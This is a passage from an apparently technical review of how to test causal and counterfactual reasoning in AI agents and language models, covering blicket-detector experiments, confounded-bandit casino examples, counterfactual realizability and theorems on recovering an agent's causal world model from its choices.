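Testing A is twice as likely to refute the guess as testing C, but the ratio rewards C and penalises A. This will often happen with an agent that wrongly expects disjunctive rules, because its guesses allow too many combinations to light the machine. A better score is the proportion of the remaining hypotheses under which the test result would contradict the guess. Unlike information gain, this score requires the agent to state a guess before each test.

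Jhaveri and colleagues told models to pick one property of the last test and try its opposite, an instruction that helps people with Wason's task. On the number task, instructions of this kind raised average success from 42% to 56%. On a detector with four or eight objects, the version of Qwen3-32B that reasons at length before answering improved from 57% to 86%, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 1.31. Without that reasoning, the model's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.33 but its success fell from 64% to 56%, so running more tests that don't fit the guess is not enough.

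The scoring behind these success rates was also generous. A model could submit up to 45 guesses per episode, and the researchers counted the episode as a success if any guess was correct. A model could therefore succeed without knowing which of its guesses was right.

They also fine-tuned two models on number-task transcripts produced under this instruction. The fine-tuned models did better on the detector without the instruction, though not as well as models that were given the instruction on the detector. This suggests that a habit of testing guesses can carry over from one kind of problem to another.

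### Rules that change midway

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) ran 1,085 trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored a detector. On the standard task, the model identified the blickets and the rule every time, whether the rule was disjunctive or conjunctive. Its instructions described both rules, which made the conjunctive one much easier to think of.

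Most trials used a harder version, in which the rule changed without warning after a set number of successful activations. The machine might at first need A and B together and then, in the hardest version, C, D and E together. The researchers compared the plain model with two assisted versions, one that followed a written plan for exploring, combining, reviewing and checking, and one that had the same plan plus a smaller model that monitored for signs of a rule change.

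| 50 trials each | Plain model | With plan | With plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without lighting the machine again after the change | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct, among those that did light it again | 22 of 30 (73%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 41 of 43 (95%) |
| Correct overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The remaining trials ended before the rule changed, and all of those answers were correct. The second row suggests that the plan helped a great deal when the model kept exploring, even though overall accuracy shows no benefit. It also suggests that the plan led more often to a rule change that the model then failed to notice, a problem the monitor corrected.

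Alderete and colleagues call the measure in the second row reasoning-eligible accuracy, and they devised it after seeing early results. It is meant to score success given the evidence the agent has seen, but it counts only agents that lit the machine again, which requires putting C, D and E on it together. It excludes an agent that saw A and B stop working and then gave up, although that agent also had evidence of the change. In all eight of its mistakes in this row, the plain model named all five objects as blickets. It had found a combination that worked but had not narrowed it down.

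It would be fairer to give every agent the same record of a rule change and ask what it concludes, as GX-Chen and colleagues did with stable rules. Researchers could then score each agent's own exploration separately.

The plan and monitor did not help reliably with two other kinds of rule. When the correct objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, all three versions were right in 73% to 77% of trials. When the order of the objects mattered, the plain model succeeded in 20% of trials and the fully assisted one in 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

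The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and already score close to the maximum on small detectors with stable rules. The standard task can therefore probably no longer separate the leading models of late 2026. Detectors that are unreliable, follow rules that depend on order, or change without notice leave more room for scores to differ.

### Making the machine go without naming anything

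Most of these tests end with a question such as "Is object 2 a blicket?" The agent explores by choosing actions, but its score depends partly on how it interprets the word "blicket". A language model might have learned exactly which combinations light the machine and still answer that an object is not a blicket because it does nothing alone. This would look like a preference for disjunctive rules. GX-Chen and colleagues tried several wordings, including a mathematical definition of a blicket, and the preference persisted, so wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

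Asking the agent to light the machine avoids the question. But an agent rewarded only for lighting the machine should always put every block on it, as Kosoy and colleagues point out in their study of children. A small penalty for each block moved would remove this shortcut.

Suppose A and B are blickets, C is not, and each block moved costs 0.2 points. After exploring, the agent has one attempt to start an empty machine and one attempt to stop a full one, and earns 1 point for each success. These are its best choices:

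| Rule | Start an empty machine | Stop a full machine |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | Add A or B (0.8 points) | Remove A and B (0.6 points) |
| Conjunctive | Add A and B (0.6 points) | Remove A or B (0.8 points) |

Moving all three blocks always works but earns only 0.4. The agent's choices show which blocks it thinks are blickets and which rule it thinks applies, without it having to name either. An agent that is unsure of the rule will move two blocks unless it is more than 80% confident that one is enough.

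With only three blocks, an agent may already have seen the combinations that light the machine and just repeat them. New blocks on the same machine test whether it has learned an overhypothesis. After the agent has found the machine to be conjunctive, the experimenter shows that a new block, D, fails alone, but that D and another new block, F, light the machine together. The agent then has one attempt to light it, with the same charges. If it expects the conjunctive rule to continue, it will use D and F. If it has gone back to expecting a disjunctive rule, it will use F alone, and the machine will not light.

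## Tests of counterfactual dependence

An agent that has thoroughly explored a blicket detector can predict how any set of blocks will affect it. Even if this interventional knowledge is complete, the agent may not be able to infer what would have happened in a particular trial if it had acted differently.

### Two machines that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a slot machine has two buttons, and a player can press one of them in each round. The machine first tosses a hidden coin to decide which buttons pay. It comes in two versions:

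| Coin | Shared luck: left | Shared luck: right | Single prize: left | Single prize: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Pays | Pays | Pays | Nothing |
| Tails | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Pays |

In both versions, each button pays half the time, so a player could press each one a million times without learning which version it was. If the player presses left and wins nothing, the coin landed tails. Pressing right instead would also have won nothing on the shared-luck machine, but it would have won on the single-prize machine.

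Under the definitions in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models*, the two machines are interventionally equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent. If a machine switched at random between the two versions, the probability that the right button would have won the lost round could be anything from 0 to 1, and each button would still produce a win half the time.

The machines illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result by Bareinboim and colleagues about the three levels. It implies that, except in special cases, for any structural causal model there is another that gives the same probabilities for the outcomes of every experiment but a different probability for some counterfactual.

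*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that fully deterministic models are one of the special cases in which interventional knowledge also settles counterfactual questions. If the left button always pays and the right one never does, a player who knows what each button does also knows what it would have done. A test of counterfactual knowledge therefore needs an element of chance. A detector that never makes mistakes doesn't provide one, so an agent could answer every "what if" question from a table of experimental results.

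The theorem limits what an agent can learn from experimental results alone. An agent that gives the right answer about the lost round must have used something else, such as a look inside the machine or an assumption about how it works. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives a medical example, the probability that physical activity is both necessary and sufficient to cause a person's diabetes, which no trial can measure. Researchers can set this probability to zero only by assuming, without data to show it, that activity never causes diabetes.

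### Keeping the noise of the last trial

In the third experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, the reward depended on a counterfactual. As before, the agent made four interventions on an unfamiliar causal graph and then took a quiz, in which the environment forced one variable to −5 and the agent had to pick the variable with the highest value. The environment normally draws new random noise for every step, but this time it reused the noise from the fourth step in the quiz. The agent therefore had to work out which variable would have been highest in the fourth step if the quiz's intervention had replaced its own.

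Suppose A affects both B and C with weight −1, and the quiz forces A to −5. B and C then both average 5, so an agent that knows only the graph has no reason to prefer either. But suppose that in the fourth step the agent had set A to +5 and seen B at −4.9 and C at −5.1. The three steps of a counterfactual calculation then give:

1. **Abduction:** without noise both variables would have been at −5, so the noise was +0.1 for B and −0.1 for C.
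2. **Action:** A changes from +5 to −5.
3. **Prediction:** B will be 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 and C will be 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so the agent should pick B.

Reversing the signs of the remembered values was a shortcut that worked well in the earlier experiment with interventions. Here it would give 4.9 for B and 5.1 for C, and the agent would pick the wrong variable, because the effect of A changes sign but the noise does not.

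The agent that could use the kept noise earned more than the agent from the earlier experiment, which faced new noise in the quiz (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵). The gain appeared only when two or more variables tied for the highest expected value and the noise decided between them. This is good evidence that the agent used the noise, because a generally better agent would also have earned more when one variable was clearly the best.

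The effect is reliable but small. When two variables are tied and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, always picking the higher one earns only about 0.06 points more than picking at random, compared with a total reward of about 5.

An agent could also get the example right without working out the noise. B was higher than C in the fourth step (−4.9 against −5.1), so an agent that breaks ties by picking the variable that was higher last time would choose B. This rule fails when the agent's last intervention has pushed the tied variables apart. For example, if another variable, D, raises C but not B, and the agent's last intervention set D to +5, C will be about 5 higher than B whatever the noise. The agent then has to subtract D's effect before comparing B and C. Counting only episodes of this kind would make the test stricter.

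### A replayed past or a lasting hidden state

Even an agent that passed the stricter test might not be reasoning about the past. In every training episode, the noise of the fourth step carried over to the fifth. From the agent's side, this is the same as a world in which some hidden condition, such as the wind, stays constant for two steps. The agent can estimate the wind from what it has just seen and predict what its next action will do in that wind. This is an ordinary forecast of an intervention's result, given some earlier observations:

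P(B | do(A = −5), readings from the fourth step)

The formula gives the same answer as the counterfactual calculation because the two questions are equivalent in this environment. Adding a signal for whether the noise will carry over would show whether the agent can ignore old noise when it no longer matters. It would still not distinguish the two interpretations, because "this round repeats the last one" and "the wind has not changed" lead to the same choice in every case, so no reward can favour one over the other.

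Experiment 3 therefore shows that a network trained only by reward can learn to infer hidden circumstances from one outcome and apply them to a different action. This is most of what a counterfactual calculation requires. The experiment does not show that the agent distinguishes what might have happened from what is about to happen.

### The greedy casino

A counterfactual can also affect a choice without any replay. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), invented a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2, that takes advantage of its customers' habits. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. Sober gamblers prefer M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers have the opposite preference. They do not know that these two facts influence them. The casino detects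 both and sets each machine's chance of paying accordingly:

| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally likely, so the win rates are simple averages:

- Following one's inclination: (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15%
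- Always playing M1: (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30%
- Always playing M2: (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30%
- Going against one's inclination: (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45%

In the story, the law requires gambling machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Gamblers who choose a machine by coin toss win 30% of the time, so a state inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random measures exactly 30% and finds nothing wrong, although ordinary customers win 15% of the time.

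In the standard notation, P(win | M1) = 0.15 and P(win | do(M1)) = 0.30, and both figures are the same for M2. So neither watching other gamblers nor running the inspector's experiment gives an agent a reason to prefer either machine. Standard learning algorithms that ignored the inclination did no better than chance. But going against one's inclination wins 45% of the time. This selects the better machine in every row, so even a gambler who could see both hidden facts could not do better.

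### The regret decision criterion

The rule that Bareinboim and colleagues propose is the regret decision criterion. Before acting, the agent notes which machine, x, it is about to play. It then chooses the machine, a, with the highest value of

E[Y_{X=a} | X = x]

where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expression means the average winnings from machine a in those rounds where the agent would naturally have played x. It is a counterfactual quantity when a and x differ, because it concerns what M2 would pay to people who would in fact have played M1.

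With two machines, the agent can calculate this from the two sets of records. Half the gamblers are inclined to play each machine, and M1 pays 15% to those inclined to play it and 30% to people assigned at random. So:

0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × E[Y_{X=M1} | X = M2]

and the unknown term must be 0.45.

With more machines, the records are no longer enough to determine each win rate. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (2017) describes a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time if they follow their inclination and 40% if they choose at random. For each machine, the same kind of equation shows that the win rates for the three groups of gamblers who prefer other machines add up to 140%, but not what each rate is. The actual rates are 60%, 50% and 30%. A gambler who avoids the preferred machine and chooses at random among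 the other three wins about 47% of the time, while one who knows the best alternative for each inclination wins 60%.

The agent can find the missing rates by randomising within each intention. It stops just before acting, records its intended choice, picks the actual machine at random, and keeps a separate average for every combination of intention and action. In the original casino, the averages would approach these values:

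| Intended machine | Actually plays M1 | Actually plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 15% | 45% |
| M2 | 45% | 15% |

The inspector's experiment also randomises the machine, but it discards the intention and so measures only the average of each column, 30%.

The greedy casino is not the best test for telling the three kinds of knowledge apart, because agents guided by observation or by ordinary experiments have no preference in it. A second casino in the 2015 paper works better. Its payouts, averaged for each intention, are:

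| Intended machine | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40% | 60% |
| M2 | 30% | 15% |

Observational, interventional and counterfactual knowledge each lead to a different pattern of choices in this task. People who play machine M1 by inclination win 40% of the time, and those who play M2 by inclination win 15%, so an agent guided by observation will always play M1. When machines are assigned at random, players win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2, so an agent guided by experiments will always play M2. An agent that takes its intention into account will always play the machine it did not intend to play, and will win 45% of the time.

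However, an agent that always acted against its inclination would succeed in both casinos. A test should also include casinos where following the inclination works better, and give the agent time in each casino to find out which kind it is in.

### Inclination as one more feature

The regret decision criterion is defined by a counterfactual, but an agent can apply it without reasoning counterfactually. It only needs to treat its inclination as an observed fact about the situation and learn which machine pays best given that inclination. This means learning P(win | do(a), inclination = x), an interventional probability conditioned on the inclination. Forney and colleagues themselves describe the criterion as equivalent to an interventional quantity.

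Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, proves a general version of this. Acting on one's natural choice in the original causal graph gives the same results as an ordinary intervention in a larger graph that has separate variables for the natural choice and the final action. In one example, a driver turns the steering wheel, and a computer detects the movement and decides which way the car goes. Road conditions affect both the driver's choice and the risk of a crash, so the computer can use the driver's movement as a sensor reading, even if it can't see the road.

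The simulations in the 2015 paper also support this simpler interpretation. Bareinboim and colleagues compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a player who could see both hidden facts, over 1,000 rounds:

| Learner | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in the second casino |
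|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats the inclination as one more feature | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Uses the regret decision criterion | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the greedy casino, treating the inclination as an ordinary feature removed about 93% of the regret. The third learner did even better, but it also started with other gamblers' win rates in its table and gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better. Its advantage shows the value of knowing that those records apply when the agent follows its inclination. This causal knowledge speeds up learning but does not change which choice is best.

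Bareinboim and colleagues object to treating inclination as just another feature, because deciding which variables an agent can safely use in this way requires understanding how the data arose. This is a good reason for a designer to think causally. But once the inclination is among the agent's inputs, the agent can pass the test by keeping a running average of the reward for each combination of inclination and action.

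The simulated gamblers did not have to examine their own inclinations either, because the program calculated each inclination from the hidden facts and gave it to the learner as an input. It is less clear what an inclination would add for a trained network. A network's choice depends on its inputs, its memory and perhaps some random numbers, so its inclination contains no information about the world that those inputs and memory lack. The inclination can help only a part of the system that has no access to what produced it. A tester could arrange this by training one policy to imitate gamblers, given their condition and the lights, and then giving a second policy only the first one's proposed action, which would put the second policy in the same position as Skalnes's computer.

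### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reward

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) explains that experiments on counterfactuals long seemed impossible because nobody can both give the same person a treatment and withhold it. The casino avoids this problem by interrupting the gambler before the intended action. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out the limits of this method.

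If a unit, such as a patient or a round of play, can go through each causal mechanism only once, an experimenter can still observe a variable, randomise it, or change the value that reaches one of its effects while leaving the variable itself alone. For example, an auditor can edit the colour of a car in the footage used by an automated system that issues speeding tickets from video. This tests whether the system would have treated the same driving differently in a red car. The real car keeps its colour, so pedestrians and other drivers react to it as before.

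A counterfactual is realizable if some series of these actions lets the experimenter draw samples from it. To check, one lists the variables in the question and everything that helps to determine them. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can produce a sample, even with the greatest possible control over the inputs. Applied to the casino, the rule gives:

| Question | Variables needed | Realizable |
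|---|---|---|
| How often does M2 pay? | Result on M2 | Yes |
| How often would M2 pay people inclined to play M1? | Result on M2, inclination | Yes |
| Somebody inclined to play M1 played it and lost. Would M2 have paid? | Results on M1 and M2, inclination | No |
| How often would both machines have paid in the same round? | Results on M1 and M2 | No |

An experiment can therefore reward an agent for using its intention, but not for knowing, after it has seen the result of its action, what another action would have led to. The regret decision criterion does not involve regret in the everyday sense, which comes after the outcome.

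Some realizable counterfactuals contain more information than the agent's intention alone. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a social media user who wants to stay within a daily time limit on a platform that exploits her habits. She succeeds on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels like, 70% if she picks one at random, and 75% if she takes her inclination into account. She can reach 80% by also logging in on a random device to see which advertisements appear, then choosing a device for the rest of the evening. The researchers prove that no other realizable strategy does better in problems of this kind.

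In their simulations, a learner that treated the inclination and the advertisements only as extra context did much worse, and they conclude that the best strategy is not ordinary learning with more features. But that strategy still maximises the average success of each device given two things the user has already seen. A learner could estimate this average with a table of running averages if it could log in on one device and then use another. The causal insight seems to be realising that these two steps can be separated, so a test could let the agent discover this for itself.

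In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) study agents that choose among actions and use the causal graph to discard those not worth trying. Park and Lee specify which experimental controls are available, because a counterfactual can be precisely defined and still be impossible for an experimenter to test.

### Narrowing the answer without settling it

Other experiments cannot provide exact answers to the questions that fail the check. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that, without further assumptions about the mechanisms, no causal graph makes it possible to calculate an unrealizable counterfactual exactly from realizable ones. In the invented town, by contrast, the graph and a record of everyone's age were enough to calculate an interventional probability.

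The data can still limit the possible answers. Of 100 gamblers who are inclined to play M1 and do so, on average 15 win and 85 lose. Randomising within intentions shows that 45 out of 100 such people would win on M2. Anywhere from none to all of the 15 winners could be among those 45, so between 30 and 45 of the 85 losers would have won on M2. The probability that M2 would have paid for a gambler who lost on M1 is therefore between 35% and 53%. The formulas in the 2026 paper give the same range.

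A range can be enough to make a decision. In a simulated example from the same paper, a programme has to decide who should get counselling for drug addiction. For the whole population, the estimated average benefit was between −1.3 and 1.6, so counselling everyone could help or harm on average. The benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not otherwise have received counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have. The programme should therefore counsel only the people who would not otherwise have received it, even though nobody can calculate the exact benefit.

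A simulator gives an exact answer for the losing gambler, but the answer depends on how the programmer uses random numbers, even when the payout table is the same. If each round draws one random number and a machine pays when this number is below its chance of paying, the answer is 35%. If each machine has its own random number, the answer is 45%. If low numbers make M1 pay and high numbers make M2 pay, the answer is 53%. Grossmann, Mukherjee and Vollmer (2024) found the same problem in simulations of events in space and time, where statistically equivalent methods produced different counterfactuals.

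The computer in Experiment 3 ran the same noise through the same mechanisms twice, so the experiment could reward a counterfactual that no physical experiment can sample. In a physical experiment, a unit passes through each mechanism only once. Training also showed the agent how noise and effects combine in that simulator. An agent that had never experienced a replay could not have learned from experimental results which of the three casino programs it was playing, so it would be unfair to mark any answer between 35% and 53% as wrong.

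### A second press in the same round

The two-button machines suggest a simple test of forgone outcomes that needs no words. The agent presses left and sees the result. The coin stays as it fell, and the agent can now either press right or take a sure payment, where a winning press is worth 1 point. The best choice depends on both the result and the machine:

| Machine | Left paid | Left paid nothing |
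|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Press right | Take the sure payment |
| Single prize | Take the sure payment | Press right |

An agent that knows only each button's average will value the right button at 0.5 points in all four cases. If the sure payment is 0.4 points in half the episodes and 0.6 in the others, this agent will press right when the payment is 0.4 but not when it is 0.6. An agent that has worked out how the coin landed will follow the table at either payment. A habit of switching buttons after a loss gives the correct choice on the single-prize machine but the wrong one on the shared-luck machine.

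The agent first needs a way to learn which machine it has, and it can't learn this from single presses. The experimenter could open the machine after some practice rounds to show what reward each button would have given. But the agent might then memorise only whether the two results usually match or differ, which would let it pass without causal knowledge.

A stricter version would use machines with visible parts. During practice, the agent would learn separately what each part does, such as a pipe that supplies both buttons or a gate that sends a single prize to one side. It would then be given a machine that combines familiar parts in a new way, and the experimenter would count only its first choice. To succeed, the agent would have to use the mechanism to work out what the first result implies about the other button. But because the coin is still in place, the agent would again be predicting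 a result that it can still obtain.

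## Reconstructing an agent's causal model from its choices

Each test so far compares an agent's choices with the predictions of a few rival accounts. With enough choices, a tester can instead calculate which probabilities the agent is acting on. This is like offering someone a series of bets to find out how likely they think rain is. The tester changes the environment or the goal in small steps until the agent's choice switches, then works out which probability would make both options equally good at that point.

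### Finding the switching point

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing Y, which is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The guess has no effect on whether food arrives. If the agent guesses 0, this shows only that it treats food as less than 50% likely.

The tester then tells the agent that somebody will force Y to 1 with probability q, by delivering food from outside, and will otherwise leave everything as usual. If food arrives with probability p in the usual case, its overall probability is now:

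P(Y = 1) = q + (1 − q) × p

An agent that wants points should switch its guess to 1 when this rises above one half. At the switching point the two guesses are equally good, so:

p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, its implied p is 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. The agent never has to state a probability. If it instead guesses 1 from the start, the tester forces Y to 0 with probability q, and p = 0.5 / (1 − q) at the q where the agent switches.

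Richens and Everitt use this method in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They estimate the switching point by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent gives each answer. With 1,000 draws, the estimate in this example would typically be off by about 0.015. If the agent switches only once, repeatedly halving the range is much quicker, and ten questions locate the switching point to within about 0.001.

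### Forcing a second variable

The tester can repeat the procedure while forcing another variable, X, to different values. If the switching point changes with the value of X, the agent is acting as if X affects Y.

In the invented common-cause example, a tone and food come whenever the light does, in 20% of trials, and never otherwise. These are the probabilities of food implied by two agents' switching points:

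| What the tester forces | Agent guided by consequences | Agent guided by correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tone on | 0.2 | 1 |
| Tone off | 0.2 | 0 |
| Light on | 1 | 1 |
| Light off | 0 | 0 |

The agent guided by consequences still switches at 0.375 when the tone is forced, so the tone has no effect on food in its implied model. The other agent's implied model includes such an effect, although none exists.

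The same procedure can measure weaker effects. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through a case in which X is forced to 0. The agent switches its choice when Y is left alone with probability 5/7 and forced to 1 with probability 2/7, which implies that P(Y = 1) is 0.3. With X forced to 1, the implied probability is 0.9, so X affects Y. To check that the effect is direct, the tester changes X while holding every other variable fixed.

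### The theorem about changing environments

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, this method can recover the whole causal model upstream of the reward. The tester needs to know the agent's best policy under each of a large set of changes to the environment. These policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward, including those the agent never observes.

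These changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. Examples include setting a variable to a constant and flipping every yes to a no. The changes also include mixtures, which apply such rules with chosen probabilities, as the tester did with q.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not alter any part of the environment that affects the reward.
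- No single policy is best for every possible set of probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the changes.
- The list of variables includes all common causes.
- The tester knows which variables there are and how the reward depends on them.

"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, if X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and the expected reward depends only on the average, no choice could reveal that X affects Y.

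The proof works backwards from the reward, starting with the variables that affect it directly, then using what it has recovered to interpret the effect of forcing variables further upstream. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that an agent that can control its reward despite disturbances must take account of whatever influences the reward, whatever influences those influences, and so on.

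Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that the causal model is enough to find the best policy after any such change. Suppose an agent learns to predict Y from records of X and Y that fit X causing Y and Y causing X equally well. Together, the two proofs imply that no training method can guarantee that the agent will cope with every change to both variables, because the records don't contain the information this requires.

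The recovered model determines the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals, because an agent would place the same bets on the two slot machines that no experiment can tell apart.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents are rarely optimal, so a further theorem allows for regret, the average reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If an agent's regret is at most δ in every changed environment, the tester can recover an approximate model. For small δ, the largest possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

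In the food example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 points may give either answer when the probability of food is between 0.475 and 0.525. If the true p is 0.2, the agent may switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, so the tester's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24. With a regret of up to 0.1 points, the range of estimates is about twice as wide, from 0.11 to 0.27.

The procedure misses weak effects first. Suppose forcing X raises the true probability of food from 0.20 to 0.25. With a regret of up to 0.05, the two estimates could overlap, and the tester could not be sure that X had any effect. The procedure leaves out arrows that are uncertain in this way, so it does not add false ones.

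Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, one of which affected the other. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in average reward between the two options, the method correctly identified which variable affected the other in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

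The researchers calculated the best decision for the simulated agent, rather than training a network, and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. The result shows that the reconstruction tolerates errors, but it is not evidence that training produces agents this competent.

### When the decision changes the environment

The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment, such as guessing, diagnosing or classifying. It does not cover a rat pressing a lever, a child putting a block on a detector, or most reinforcement learning tasks. In the food example, the tester learns what the agent expects when somebody else forces the tone, but not what it expects from its own actions.

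*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that, as Richens and Everitt expected, the result extends to tasks where the agent's action affects the reward through the environment. The method also applies to some sequences of decisions with partly hidden states, and to several agents in one environment. Under certain conditions, the tester can recover the full model from one robust agent and use it to find the best policies for the others.

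A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the agent receives a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler.

The workshop version makes nine assumptions, one of which requires the tester to know much of the causal model in advance. The tester must know the direct causes and effects of the decision, any other direct causes of those effects, all the arrows between these variables, and the probabilities for every environmental variable that the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, the tester already knows every arrow in the graph and how the sprinkler affects the grass, and only has to recover how common each month is and how often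 it rains in that month.

That version of the method can therefore show what an agent's choices imply about the rest of the environment, but it takes the immediate effects of the agent's own action as given. The common-cause test is better for finding out whether an agent knows those effects.

### Changing the goal instead

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) leaves the environment unchanged and varies the goal. The agent acts over many steps in an environment with a finite number of states. It can observe the current state and get from any state to any other. Its goals are instructions such as "reach A, then reach B", and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

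The tester wants to recover the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. This is interventional knowledge of the effects of the agent's own actions, which the 2024 theorem could not provide.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which closes again after each push. The tester asks it to achieve one of these:

- Move left first, then have the door open at most k times in the next 20 pushes.
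- Move right first, then have the door open more than k times in the next 20 pushes.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its first move is in effect a bet on that number. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the chance of at most 5 openings is 42%, and the chance of at most 6 is 61%. A competent robot will therefore move right when k is 5 or less and left when k is 6 or more. The switch at 6 suggests a probability of 6/20 = 0.3, though any probability between about 0.28 and 0.33 would produce the same switch. A longer series of pushes would narrow the range.

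The theorem assumes that the agent makes no random choices. For every goal up to depth n, it must also succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is then at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3, this gives:

| Depth of goals | Agent achieves 90% of the best success rate | Agent achieves 50% of the best success rate |
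|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Depth matters more than reliability here. An agent that achieves very long goals at half the best possible success rate reveals more than one that is nearly optimal at goals a tenth as long. But even great depth may not reveal rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the agent with a depth of 1,000 and 90% of the best success rate has an error bound of 0.0015, which is large enough that the agent could treat the event as impossible.

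Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method may therefore work on agents that are only competent on average, at least in an environment this small.

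### Less than a causal graph

An agent that can achieve any goal may still know less about causes than one that can adapt to any change. Suppose pressing a button makes a lamp light and a bell ring in the same step. The agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination of lamp and bell is after each action. It needs to know whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp only if somebody interferes, for example by removing the lamp.

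Richens and colleagues make this point about any two variables that change in the same step. Changing the goal therefore shows what the agent's choices imply about its own actions, while changing the environment can also show the causal arrows between other variables.

### Agents that consider only the next step

Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, which are optimal only for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. They prove that such an agent's policy cannot be used to derive useful bounds on any transition probability, so an agent can be optimal for these goals without having learned the probabilities.

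An agent only needs to rank two actions to choose between them. An agent that wants a door open will choose the better of two tools whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Its choice may show which tool it expects to work better, but not how often it expects either to work.

In the food example, an agent that makes a single guess reveals an exact probability because the tester supplies a known probability, q, for comparison. In the either-or goals, repetition provides the comparison, because the agent has to weigh different numbers of successes. A myopic agent in a fixed environment faces neither comparison, so an experimenter who wants to test such an agent should change the environment, not the goal.

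### Agents that act at random or cannot see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise their choices. The tester looks at which first move the agent makes more than half the time. The agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between the two options by coin toss would always achieve at least half and reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as goals get deeper, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise.

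Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent does not randomise. The tester could let the robot choose between having the door open on the next push and having it stay shut for the next s pushes. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the door stays shut three times in a row 34% of the time and four times in a row 24% of the time. The robot will therefore choose staying shut when s is 3 and opening when s is 4. From these two choices, the tester can infer that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32. The agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than in the 2025 theorem, and the error shrinks faster with depth.

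The theorem's extension to partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Strangely, this means an optimal agent's choices would reveal the probabilities of moving between states that it can't tell apart. Cifuentes explains that these goals have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can do no better than act at random until the required events happen. Only that first move, the bet, depends on the probabilities. The agent may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has.

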